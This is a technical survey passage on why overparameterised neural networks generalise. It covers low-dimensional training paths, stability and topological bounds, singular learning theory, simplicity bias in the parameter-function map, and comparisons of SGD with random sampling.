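Networks with very different weights can compute similar functions, so it may be better to compare their predictions than their weights. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. For each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a network gives ten probabilities that add up to 1, so any nine determine the tenth. Its predictions are therefore a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, and training moves this point along a path.

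"The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold" reports on 2,296 training configurations that varied in architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation and starting weights. Saving each network at about 70 moments during training gave 151,407 points. The paper then looks for a low-dimensional map that preserves the distances between these points. By its measure, three dimensions captured 76% of the structure and 50 captured 98%. A smaller experiment on ImageNet gave 84% and 96%.

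Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because most networks start by giving every class about the same probability and end close to the true training labels. But their paths also agree between those two points, where they differ from the shortest route. Networks that had first memorised random labels soon joined the same path too.

However, the map describes predictions on the training images and gives little information about predictions on new ones. A large residual network had a median training error of 0.0% and a median test error of 9.6%, while a fully connected network had 1.5% and 39.7%. Networks can follow almost the same path on the training set and still generalise very differently. A map that preserves most of the distances may also miss many individual labels, and shattering depends on those labels.

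Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, trace the low dimension to the task. They note that deep networks can fit random data, so a lack of flexibility cannot be the cause. Linear models trained directly on pixels sweep out a similar region, and their training is simple enough to solve exactly. If rₜ lists the errors on the training examples after *t* steps, then

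rₜ = (I − αK)ᵗ r₀

where α is the step size and K is the matrix of correlations between inputs. Along each eigenvector of K, the error shrinks at a rate set by the eigenvalue. For images, text and sound, these eigenvalues fall off roughly geometrically.

Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1, each later one is smaller by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and α is 0.5. After 1,000 steps, training has removed most of the error along the first seven eigenvectors and little of it along the tenth and later ones. Training ten times as long adds only two or three more directions. The number of dimensions depends on the data and the length of training, regardless of how many weights the model has. It also depends on the starting weights, because large random ones spread the paths out.

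In this linear model, stopping after 1,000 steps limits the reachable set. Random labels have errors along all the eigenvectors, so most of that error would remain. But the limit disappears if training continues until the model fits those labels too, as the deep networks in the random-label experiments did. The shared path is therefore better evidence about the output set on natural data than about what training could reach.

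### The training path as a hypothesis class

Another approach makes the path itself the hypothesis class. It contains only the networks that one training run visits, at most one per step. Leroux and colleagues show that many recent bounds of this kind share a template. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants, every network on the path satisfies

true error − training error ≤ √( (complexity of the path + data dependence + ln(1/δ)) / n )

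One way the complexity term can describe the path's geometry is by its *fractal dimension*, which measures how quickly the number of balls needed to cover the path grows as the balls shrink. If halving the radius doubles the number, the dimension is 1, as for a smooth curve. A jagged path can have a higher dimension. But real training takes a finite number of steps, and any finite set of points has dimension zero, so fractal dimension strictly applies only to an idealised, continuous version of training.

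Topological measures work for finite sets. The *lifetime sum* is based on the shortest tree of straight links that connects all the networks on the path. It is the sum of the link lengths, each raised to a power between 0 and 1. A path that stays mostly in a few clusters has a small sum. *Magnitude* is an effective number of distinct points at a chosen scale *s*. For two points a distance *t* apart, it is 2/(1 + e⁻ˢᵗ), which is 1 if they coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart.

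The path is a small class whatever its shape, so these descriptions can't be what makes the bounds useful. Suppose someone had fixed a path of 5,000 networks before seeing the data. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the union bound would guarantee a gap of at most 1.1 percentage points for all of them, without using the path's geometry. But the actual path depends on the sample, and the data-dependence term has to account for this.

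In the topological bounds, this term is the *total mutual information* I between the sample and the path. Compare the path from training on the sample at hand with a path from training on an independent sample. The quantity eᴵ is the largest factor by which any event involving both sample and path can be more likely in the first case. For one network that is independent of the sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap above ε to exp(−2nε²). For a network trained on the sample, the probability is at most eᴵ times that. Solving for ε gives

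gap ≤ √( (I + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Suppose the inputs are fixed, the *n* labels are independent coin tosses, and a deterministic procedure fits every labelling. There are then 2ⁿ equally likely samples, and each leads to a different network. A given sample and its network occur together with probability 2⁻ⁿ, compared with 2⁻²ⁿ if the two were independent. The ratio is 2ⁿ, so I = n ln 2 and the bound is at least 59%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from guessing.

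The hypothesis class in this calculation contains only the final network, so its dimension and the logarithm of its size are both zero. The bound is still vacuous because the class depends on the training data, and the complexity penalty now comes entirely from that dependence. Showing that training visits only a low-dimensional set therefore doesn't explain generalization without a bound on how much that set depends on the data.

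That is hard for real networks. The definition of I compares probabilities over all possible samples and paths, but a training run provides only one of each. Estimating these probabilities would take an enormous number of runs. The value of I can also be infinite, for example when a deterministic procedure trains on continuous data. Other versions replace I with a PAC-Bayes penalty, which has a similar problem. Leroux and colleagues say that no usable upper bound on either is known for the optimisers people use in practice.

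### Replacing data dependence with stability

*Algorithmic stability* is a way to limit the dependence without computing path probabilities. A training procedure is β-stable if, for every dataset, replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any given example by at most β. The expectation is over the procedure's own randomness.

For a single trained network, stability limits the average gap between true error and training error. If we replace one training example with a fresh draw, the original example is new to the network trained on the altered sample, so that network's average loss on it is the true error. For the network trained on the original sample, the loss on that example is part of the training error. Stability means these two losses differ by at most β. Averaging over all training examples therefore bounds the average gap by β, without using the number of weights.

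Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, extend this from one network to a path. They require that if J training examples change, every network on the old path has a counterpart on the new one whose expected loss on any example differs by at most Jβ. They then divide the sample into blocks of J examples. If fresh examples replace a block, the new path doesn't depend on the original block, so ordinary uniform convergence works for that block. The price is the difference between the two paths. Averaged over samples, the largest gap anywhere on the path is at most

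2R + 2Jβ

where R is the average Rademacher complexity of the path on J fresh examples. For a path of T networks, R is at most √(2 ln T / J). Larger blocks reduce R but increase the stability term. With J = 1 and a single network, the formula reduces to the ordinary stability bound, apart from a factor of 2. With J = *n* and a fixed class, for which β is zero, it becomes the classical Rademacher bound. The best block size in between gives a bound proportional to β to the power 1/3, apart from the complexity factor. If β shrinks like 1/n, the bound shrinks only like n⁻¹ᐟ³, more slowly than the classical n⁻¹ᐟ².

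Tuci and colleagues prove that SGD satisfies the condition if the loss is smooth enough and the step sizes shrink quickly enough. But their general proof adds up the instability of all the steps. Even for convex losses, which have no separate valleys, this can give a β of the order of T²/n for T steps and n examples. With 500 steps and 50,000 examples, T²/n is 5, but an error can't exceed 1.

There is a deeper obstacle for networks that can fit random labels, because stability in this sense must hold on every dataset, including the randomly labelled ones on which Zhang and colleagues' networks had a gap of about 90 points. By the single-network argument, their training procedures cannot have a β below about 0.9. The same obstacle applied to the reachable set. A useful β would require either a weaker kind of stability that holds only on typical samples from the task, or a training procedure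 too short or gentle to memorise.

### Are the path bounds numerically useful?

Tuci and colleagues estimated their bound for two small networks. One was a vision transformer with about 1.2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The other was GraphSAGE, a network for graphs with about 0.2 million weights, trained on digits converted into graphs. They trained the already-trained networks for another 500 steps on new data, then repeated this with 50 of the new examples replaced. They estimated β from the difference between the two training paths.

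The table shows their results for batches of 64 examples. Their formula for the best block size has the wrong sign in one exponent, so they used blocks that were too small. The last column applies the correct formula to the same estimates of β.

| Network | Learning rate | Largest measured gap | Published estimate | With the best block size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | higher | 10.2% | 104% | 68% |
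| Vision transformer | lower | 7.2% | 68% | 53% |
| GraphSAGE | higher | 5.5% | 76% | 56% |
| GraphSAGE | lower | 4.6% | 48% | 35% |

These numbers are far smaller than the VC bounds, and most of them would rule out chance-level accuracy on tasks with ten or a hundred classes. Like the measured gaps, they are smaller for the lower learning rate. But they are estimates of a bound, not proven guarantees. Tuci and colleagues acknowledge that their β is optimistic, because the theorem requires the worst possible example and they could check only a few hundred.

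Their algorithm also averages the change over those examples. For the vision transformer at the lower learning rate, β = 0.000216 means that about 1% of predictions differed after 50 examples were replaced. If even one possible example changed from right to wrong in every run, β would have to be at least 1/50, and the best bound would be about 240%.

The setting is also easier than training from scratch. The 500 steps started from a trained network, and the bound treats that network's weights as fixed in advance, so it doesn't explain why the earlier training produced a good network. The path's topology also doesn't affect the numbers, which depend on the path only through the number of steps, as ln 500.

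In separate experiments with 5,000 further steps, Tuci and colleagues found that lifetime sums and magnitudes correlated with the largest gap. The correlations weakened with more data, especially for GraphSAGE. The topological measures tended to grow with the sample size. Like some of the measures in the previous section, they may help compare training settings, but so far they have not led to a small proven bound.

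### Counting flat directions

*Singular learning theory*, developed mainly by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, looks at the region around a solution instead of the route to it. Many weight settings of a network compute the same function. For example, one can multiply the weights going into a ReLU by two and halve those coming out. The solutions therefore form valleys, which can cross. The theory replaces the number of weights with a *learning coefficient* λ, which measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the tolerance for error does:

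volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum ≈ constant × ε^λ

Logarithmic factors can also appear. Take two weights between −1 and 1, and allow a loss of up to ε = 0.0001.

| Loss | Shape of the minimum | Share of weights within ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a point | 0.008% | 1 |
| w₁² | a line | 1% | ½ |
| (w₁w₂)² | two crossing lines | 5.6% | ½, with a logarithm |

An ordinary minimum in *d* dimensions has λ = d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. This number can be fractional, and it can differ between solutions in the same network.

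For large networks, λ usually cannot be calculated exactly, but it can be estimated by randomly sampling weights near a solution, with probability proportional to exp(−t × excess loss). If the volume follows the formula above, the average excess loss is λ/t, so multiplying the measured average by *t* gives λ. This estimate describes the neighbourhood of one trained network, so it does not limit what the architecture could learn from other labels.

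The coefficient matters because of what it implies for Bayesian learning, in which one starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it on the data. In a discussion below Joar Skalse's critical essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, gives the expected error on new data for large *n* as

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution itself, and ν measures how the loss fluctuates across the updated distribution. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a model with a million weights can generalise well if λ and ν are small. Among solutions with equal loss, the updated distribution also concentrates increasingly on those with a small λ as the data grow.

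Skalse accepts the theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks generalise. One objection is that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where VC theory already guarantees good generalisation, while the puzzle is why networks generalise from small samples.

His main objection is that a small λ need not mean a simple function. The theory holds for a wide range of models and barely restricts which function each weight setting computes. Skalse illustrates this with a polynomial that has more parameters than it needs. Murfet was unsure whether the coefficients in that example come out as claimed, but agreed that such models exist. One weight is enough to build one:

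f(x) = (1 + w³)x²

At w = −1 the function is zero everywhere, and near that point the loss grows like the square of the change in w, so λ = ½. At w = 0 the function is x², and the loss grows like the sixth power of the change, so λ = 1/6. By this measure, x² is simpler than the zero function. Someone could build a large model on the same principle, in which the parameters in the flattest regions give functions that predict badly.

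In his reply, Murfet separates two questions. The first is how an overparameterised model can generalise at all. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining this, provided that the large-sample limit is appropriate and SGD behaves enough like Bayesian learning. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, which he agrees the theory does not explain. In 2023 the exact results covered only a few kinds of network, such as deep linear networks, whose λ stays bounded however many layers they have. But he argues that the theory still makes progress by reducing the second question to why L₀, λ and ν are small for real networks and real data. Skalse calls this reduction relevant and non-trivial.

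Another participant in the discussion objects that simplicity should be defined relative to the search through weight space, not by an outside standard such as the length of a computer program. On that view, λ may be the right measure for predicting what a network learns, even where it disagrees with human intuition. Even if it is, explaining low test error also requires showing that the functions with small λ are the ones that suit real tasks. Skalse expects that they usually are for neural networks, and proposes to look for the reason in the map from weights to functions, specifically in which functions take up most of the weight space before training.

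## Do most weight settings compute simple functions?

Skalse's proposal leads back to the function prior, which keeps every function in the class but may give some far more probability than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied what they call the *parameter-function map*, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with it. The prior probability P(f) of a function f is the probability that randomly drawn weights map to f.

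### Why the shares are unequal

Different weight settings can compute the same function, as the ReLU rescaling in the last section showed. Some of this redundancy, such as the freedom to reorder the hidden units, is about the same for most functions. The prior over functions is uneven because some functions have more redundancy than others.

A network with two weights illustrates how most weight settings can compute a simple function. Suppose the network computes v · ReLU(wx), where each weight is −1, 0 or 1, and labels an input positive if the result is above 0 and negative otherwise. The only inputs are −1 and 1. Of the nine weight settings, seven label both inputs negative, one labels only the input 1 positive, and one labels only the input −1 positive. The constant function is more common because w can take any value when v is 0 or −1, whereas each of the other two functions requires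 specific values of both weights.

Similarly, according to *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026), random exploration of a continuous weight space favours functions that vary slowly as the weights change, because such functions take up more volume.

### The prior on seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior for a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and a single 0-or-1 output. The 128 possible inputs allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, different functions. They checked that the network can express almost all of these functions, so its hypothesis class is about as large as possible.

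They then drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again. When ranked from most to least common, their probabilities closely followed *Zipf's law*, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

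P(function of rank r) = 1 / (r ln N), with N = 2¹²⁸

By this formula, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws and the rarest about once in 3 × 10⁴⁰. The choice of weight distribution made little difference.

The estimated range of 39 orders of magnitude is mostly extrapolation, because ten billion draws give little information about functions with probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰. Mingard's later Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), supports the extrapolation. It repeated the measurement on sets of only 20 inputs, which have about a million labellings. A hundred million draws were enough to cover the whole range, and Zipf's law held until close to the rarest labellings. With 100 inputs, most labellings are again too rare to sample, but the height of the curve provides a check because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If probability fell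 as 1/rank^1.1 instead of 1/rank, the curve would be about seven times higher.

To find out which functions are common, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, listing its outputs for the inputs in numerical order. They measured the string's *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, which is based on a file-compression method that builds a dictionary of patterns as it scans the string. A repetitive string needs a small dictionary, so its complexity is low. All the high-probability functions had low complexity.

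### Does the measure depend on the encoding?

Listing the 128 inputs in a scrambled order would make most simple functions look complex, without changing the network or its prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that measured complexity depends on the ordering, but argue that the effect is negligible for simple orderings, such as numerical order. They also found that a function's probability correlates with measures that don't use an ordering, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how often changing a single input bit changes the output.

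The measures give different results for some functions. The parity function, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, can be defined in one short sentence. But written as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each a combination of inputs joined by "and", parity on seven bits needs 64 alternatives. Parity also has the highest possible sensitivity to input changes, because changing any input bit always changes its output. Ordinary networks have difficulty learning parity, which suggests that formula size and sensitivity describe their bias better than definition length does. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers often choose compression-based measures because they make comparison practical, and that other definitions of simplicity are possible. The claim that networks favour simple functions is well supported for several measures, but no one has identified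 the single measure that determines the prior.

### What has been proved?

The theoretical argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so experiments use substitutes such as Lempel–Ziv complexity.

Because probabilities add up to 1, at most 2ᵏ functions can have a probability of 2⁻ᵏ or more. Suppose a program lists a network's functions from most to least probable. One can then specify any of these 2ᵏ functions by its position in the list, which takes about k bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is therefore at most about k plus the length *c* of the program that makes the list. Rearranging gives

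P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

In practice, Valle Pérez and colleagues replace K(f) with a computable estimate and use two constants that depend on the network but not on the function.

The theorem proves that very probable functions are simple, as long as the network itself has a short description. It doesn't prove that every simple function is common, or even that any function is very probable. A network in which all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally probable would also satisfy the bound, and Valle Pérez and colleagues state that the argument does not prove bias. The theorem is also weak for small networks, because any function of seven bits can be described in little more than 128 bits, and a program that builds the network and ranks its functions is unlikely to be much shorter than that. The theorem therefore makes the bias observed in this network plausible but doesn't prove it.

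There are proofs of actual bias for more restricted cases. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that certain very simple networks favour functions that give most inputs the same label. In the infinite-width limit, this bias grows with the number of ReLU layers. Mingard's thesis also analyses a network with discrete weights whose architecture corresponds exactly to "or of ands" formulas, and shows that its prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas. For ordinary networks with continuous weights, the thesis relies on measurements.

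### Is the bias strong enough?

A bias towards simple functions can still be too weak to help, because there are so many more complex functions. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and a randomly drawn function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one, but functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

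Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by weakening the bias. They used the same seven-bit task with ten-layer networks whose units apply tanh, a function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. Small random weights put such a network in an *ordered* regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. Large weights put it in a *chaotic* regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Raising σ, the standard deviation of the initial weights, from 1 to 8 moved the network into the chaotic regime.

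At σ = 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely, as the cancellation predicts. At σ = 8, random draws were overwhelmingly complex. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but under Zipf's law the most common function should be about 10³⁶ times as likely as the average.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the network with the weaker bias made many more errors. On very complex targets, both did badly. They also considered a learner that picks uniformly at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data. It predicted new inputs no better than chance.

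In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues limited the size of the hypothesis class by discarding every trained function above a maximum complexity. Raising the limit beyond the complexity of the target steadily increased the unbiased learner's error, as the classical bound for finite classes predicts. It made little difference for the network with σ = 1, because adding functions to the class does little harm if the learner almost never picks them.

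Changing σ also changes how training proceeds, so the comparison does not fully isolate the prior's effect. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the complexity of the trained functions without using any training runs. A function with error ε fits *m* random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. They multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by this factor, taking ε from the most accurate functions they found at that level. The prediction matched the main features of the training results at both values of σ, which is good evidence that the prior accounts for most of the difference on this task. The next section covers whether SGD generally picks functions in proportion to the prior.

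The evidence from images is less direct, because the image tasks were too large for Mingard and colleagues to repeat the calculation that worked on seven bits. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs also did worse with larger σ and more layers. On the digits, random networks with a larger σ had more images close to a decision boundary, which Arpit and colleagues had used as a sign of complexity.

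### Zipf's law and its limits

The cancellation could also explain Zipf's law. If there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, each has a rank of about 2ᴷ. If each also has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, probability is inversely proportional to rank. Mingard's thesis reports this pattern in random fully connected, convolutional and graph networks, as well as transformers.

The thesis also proves that a flatter prior limits what a learner can achieve. Suppose probability falls as rank to the power −α, and the learner picks at random, in proportion to the prior, among the functions that fit the training data. Even if the ranking is as favourable as possible, with the true function first and the others ordered by how closely they resemble it, the error on unseen inputs does not go to zero when α is less than 1. With half of all inputs used for training, the formula in the thesis gives these limits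 for a very large number of inputs:

| Exponent α | Lowest possible error on the other half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 29% |

This is again because a function that gets more of the unseen inputs wrong is less likely, but there are many more such functions. When α is below 1, their number outweighs their lower probability. A prior steeper than Zipf's law can instead make some functions so improbable that the learner underfits them.

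However, Zipf's law is not sufficient for good learning, because it doesn't specify which functions get the large shares. The thesis gives the example of a prior that treats every pair of inputs as equally similar. This prior follows Zipf's law closely but contains no information about the inputs, so it can't help a network tell a cat from a dog. The thesis also finds that different architectures rank the same functions differently. Its explanation of Zipf's law covers kernel methods, which very wide networks resemble. In networks of realistic width, the law has been observed but not explained.

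### The architecture sets the bias

Also, not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs. With two inputs, this gives a greyscale picture of the function. They measured the function's complexity by how quickly the brightness varies, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

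Random ReLU networks almost always computed smooth, simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian functions in place of the ReLU, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Two common components lowered complexity: residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. Multiplying internal values with each other, as transformers do, raised it. Untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 nevertheless produced fairly repetitive sequences of tokens, and replacing the activation function changed how repetitive they were.

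Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, by making its weights the coefficients of sine waves. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but the network was useless in practice because it did not generalise.

A bias towards simplicity can also hurt generalisation. Teney and colleagues tested versions of a task based on modular arithmetic in which the correct answer varied increasingly rapidly with the inputs. ReLU networks could fit the training data in every version, but they generalised only when the answer varied most slowly. Some networks with other activation functions learned all the versions once their bias was adjusted to suit the task's complexity.

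Layer width did not affect complexity in these experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues similarly expect that adding weights changes the prior little once a network can express every function. This could help explain why larger networks don't overfit as the VC bound would suggest, since extra units can enlarge the class without taking much probability away from the simple functions. However, the evidence consists of simulations rather than proofs, mostly on small networks with few inputs.

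### How large is the effective class?

An uneven prior leads to a bound through an imaginary learning method called *guess and check*. It draws random weights again and again, and returns the first network that fits the training data perfectly. If each draw fits with probability *p*, it takes 1/p draws on average. The draws don't depend on the data, so the method in effect chooses from a list of about 1/p functions fixed in advance. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, credit this argument to work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues, both from 2024, and call 1/p the size of the effective hypothesis class. The first section's bound for finite classes with a perfect fit then becomes

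true error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n

With p = 10⁻³⁰, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln(1/p) is 69.1 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the bound is 7.2%.

There is a gap in this derivation, because the number of draws depends on luck and on the sample. To close it, fix a value of *p* in advance and make the list longer, with (1/p) ln(2/δ) functions. If the sample is one that a random draw fits with probability at least *p*, the chance that nothing on the list fits is at most δ/2. The finite-class bound uses up the other δ/2. The result is

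true error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(2/δ) + ln ln(2/δ)) / n

which raises the example only to 7.4%. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a similar bound with slightly larger constants, which gives 8.0%. In their version, *p* is the probability of drawing a function that agrees with the true one on all inputs, not only on the sample. A PAC-Bayes theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues use gives 7.7% for the average error over all the networks that guessing might return, and allows *p* to be calculated from the sample itself.

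The table shows how the bound changes with *p* for 1,000 examples and two classes.

| Probability that a random draw fits | ln(1/p) | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 14 | 1.9% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 69 | 7.4% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 24% |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 693 | 70% |

The last row corresponds to random labels. The probabilities of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings of the sample sum to 1, so their average is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound is vacuous. The main advantage of this bound over the VC dimension, which is the same for all labellings, is that it depends on the labels. The same architecture can therefore have a useful guarantee on structured data and none on noise, although it can fit both.

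The bound applies to guess and check, which is far too slow to be practical. At a billion draws per second, finding a function with p = 10⁻³⁰ would take about 30 trillion years. Pakman and colleagues note that one set of experiments that actually used guessing went no further than 32 training examples.

### When is *p* large enough?

Buzaglo and colleagues prove that *p* is relatively large if a much narrower network of the same depth, the *teacher*, could have produced the labels. Their simplest case is a network with one hidden layer, no added constants, and weights that can take only Q values, one of which is zero. The wider network reproduces the teacher if some of its hidden units have the same weights as the teacher's units and the rest have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those remaining units do not matter.

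Suppose there are ten inputs, the teacher has three hidden units, the larger network has 100, and Q = 4. The larger network has 1,100 weights, but only 30 incoming weights and 100 outgoing ones have to take particular values. So *p* is at least 4⁻¹³⁰, and ln(1/p) is at most about 180. With 5,000 examples, the bound on the true error is about 3.7%, compared with 31% if the bound counts every network in the class. With 1,000 hidden units, the figures are 29% and 305%. The proven bound therefore still grows with width, but each extra hidden unit adds one weight to the penalty instead of eleven.

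The weak point is the assumption that a narrow teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that the bound would match a ResNet-50's 25% test error on ImageNet only if a network with one-twentieth as many channels in each layer, about 159,000 weights in total, could reproduce the labels exactly. They can't check whether such a network exists, because training one that small may fail to find the right weights even if they exist. Their main results also assume noiseless labels. *Deep lifts* (2026), which derives guarantees for random networks that fit their training data, notes that earlier work in this setting covered neither deep networks with continuous weights nor noisy labels.

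The other approach is to estimate *p* directly, but counting random draws works only for tiny tasks. For larger ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues treat the network as infinitely wide. Its outputs on any set of inputs then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which they use to approximate the probability of a given labelling. The approximation agreed very well with direct counting on ten MNIST images, but it can't be checked this way on thousands.

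Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, used a different method on Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the volume of the region around the trained weights in which the model's predictions stay almost the same. Random initial weights have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of falling in that region, by their estimate. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one, so counting the possible settings of the stored weights would give a smaller penalty.

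The true *p* may be much larger than the estimate, because the region surrounds only one setting of the weights and many distant settings could compute the same function. The method also tends to underestimate volume, and its simplest version gave estimates that were too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Comparisons between networks may be more informative than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that overfitted and generalised badly occupied smaller regions than those that generalised well, as one would expect if simple functions take up more of the weight space.

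## Does gradient descent add to the bias of the architecture?

According to the *volume hypothesis*, networks that generalise well take up most of the weight space that fits the training data, so almost any search that fits the data will find one, even if SGD adds no bias of its own. The more common explanation is that gradient descent has an *implicit bias* towards weight settings that generalise well, among the many that fit the data, although the loss doesn't reward this.

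Guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, can separate the two explanations. It should generalise about as well as SGD if the volume hypothesis is right, and much worse if generalisation comes mostly from SGD's implicit bias.

### Implicit bias in linear models

In a linear regression with two weights and one training example, whose input is (1, 2) and whose label is 5, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit exactly. Each gradient step changes the weights by a multiple of the input, so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves along (1, 2) and stops at w = (1, 2). This is the shortest solution, with a length of about 2.2. The weights (5, 0) also fit, but their length is 5. With more examples, the weights remain a linear combination of the training inputs, and the only exact fit of that form is again the shortest one.

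Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for classification in 2018. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the boundary with the largest margin. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after the classifier gets every example right. The examples nearest the boundary then contribute almost all of the gradient, so the boundary very slowly moves away from them.

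The regression result depends on the starting weights. From (4, −2), which is orthogonal to the input, gradient descent ends at (5, 0). Training never changes the component of the weights orthogonal to all the training inputs. If the starting weights come from an isotropic Gaussian centred at zero, the trained weights are therefore the shortest solution plus the random orthogonal component they started with. Sampling weights from the same Gaussian and keeping only exact fits gives the same distribution. In this model, gradient descent has an advantage only if it starts from smaller weights than random sampling draws.

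### Comparing SGD with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two methods function by function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated this a million times from different starting weights, stopped each run as soon as the network fitted all the training images, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. Those images have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings, and each counted as a separate function.

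For comparison, they drew a million functions from the *Bayesian posterior*, which is the function prior restricted to functions that fit the training data. Guess-and-check also samples from this posterior, but it would have taken far too long here, so they approximated the posterior by treating the network as infinitely wide.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Their two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and a weaker one for a recurrent network on film reviews. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier reported a similar match, with some signs that SGD sometimes diverges from random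 sampling.

On this evidence, the architecture and the data together can narrow 10³⁰ labellings to a few tens without any added bias from SGD. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 digits, fewer functions made up 90% of the probability, and the two methods agreed more closely.

Training and random sampling no longer agreed when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. Test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for random sampling. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under training. In this case the optimiser added a bias of its own, which made predictions worse.

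Training settings also affected test error on clean labels. With Adam, a variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased test error from 1.1% to 2.7%. Mingard and colleagues therefore separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from the question of how tuning improves networks that already generalise. They attribute the ability to generalise at all mainly to the prior.

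Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. The trained networks were finite but wide. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, and the two methods can agree exactly in linear regression, so some of the agreement may come from the choice of network.

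### Guess and check on real networks

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) proposed the volume hypothesis under that name in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, and avoided the approximation by running guess and check directly. They drew each weight of a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after training on 2 to 32 examples. The training sets had to be small because a classifier that guesses labels at random fits 32 images only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

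Bad solutions existed, since the same network could fit its training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. But the networks found by guess and check generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, and much better than linear models. Chiang and colleagues got similar results on larger samples with other gradient-free searches. They acknowledge that those experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis, because the searches don't sample the weight space evenly.

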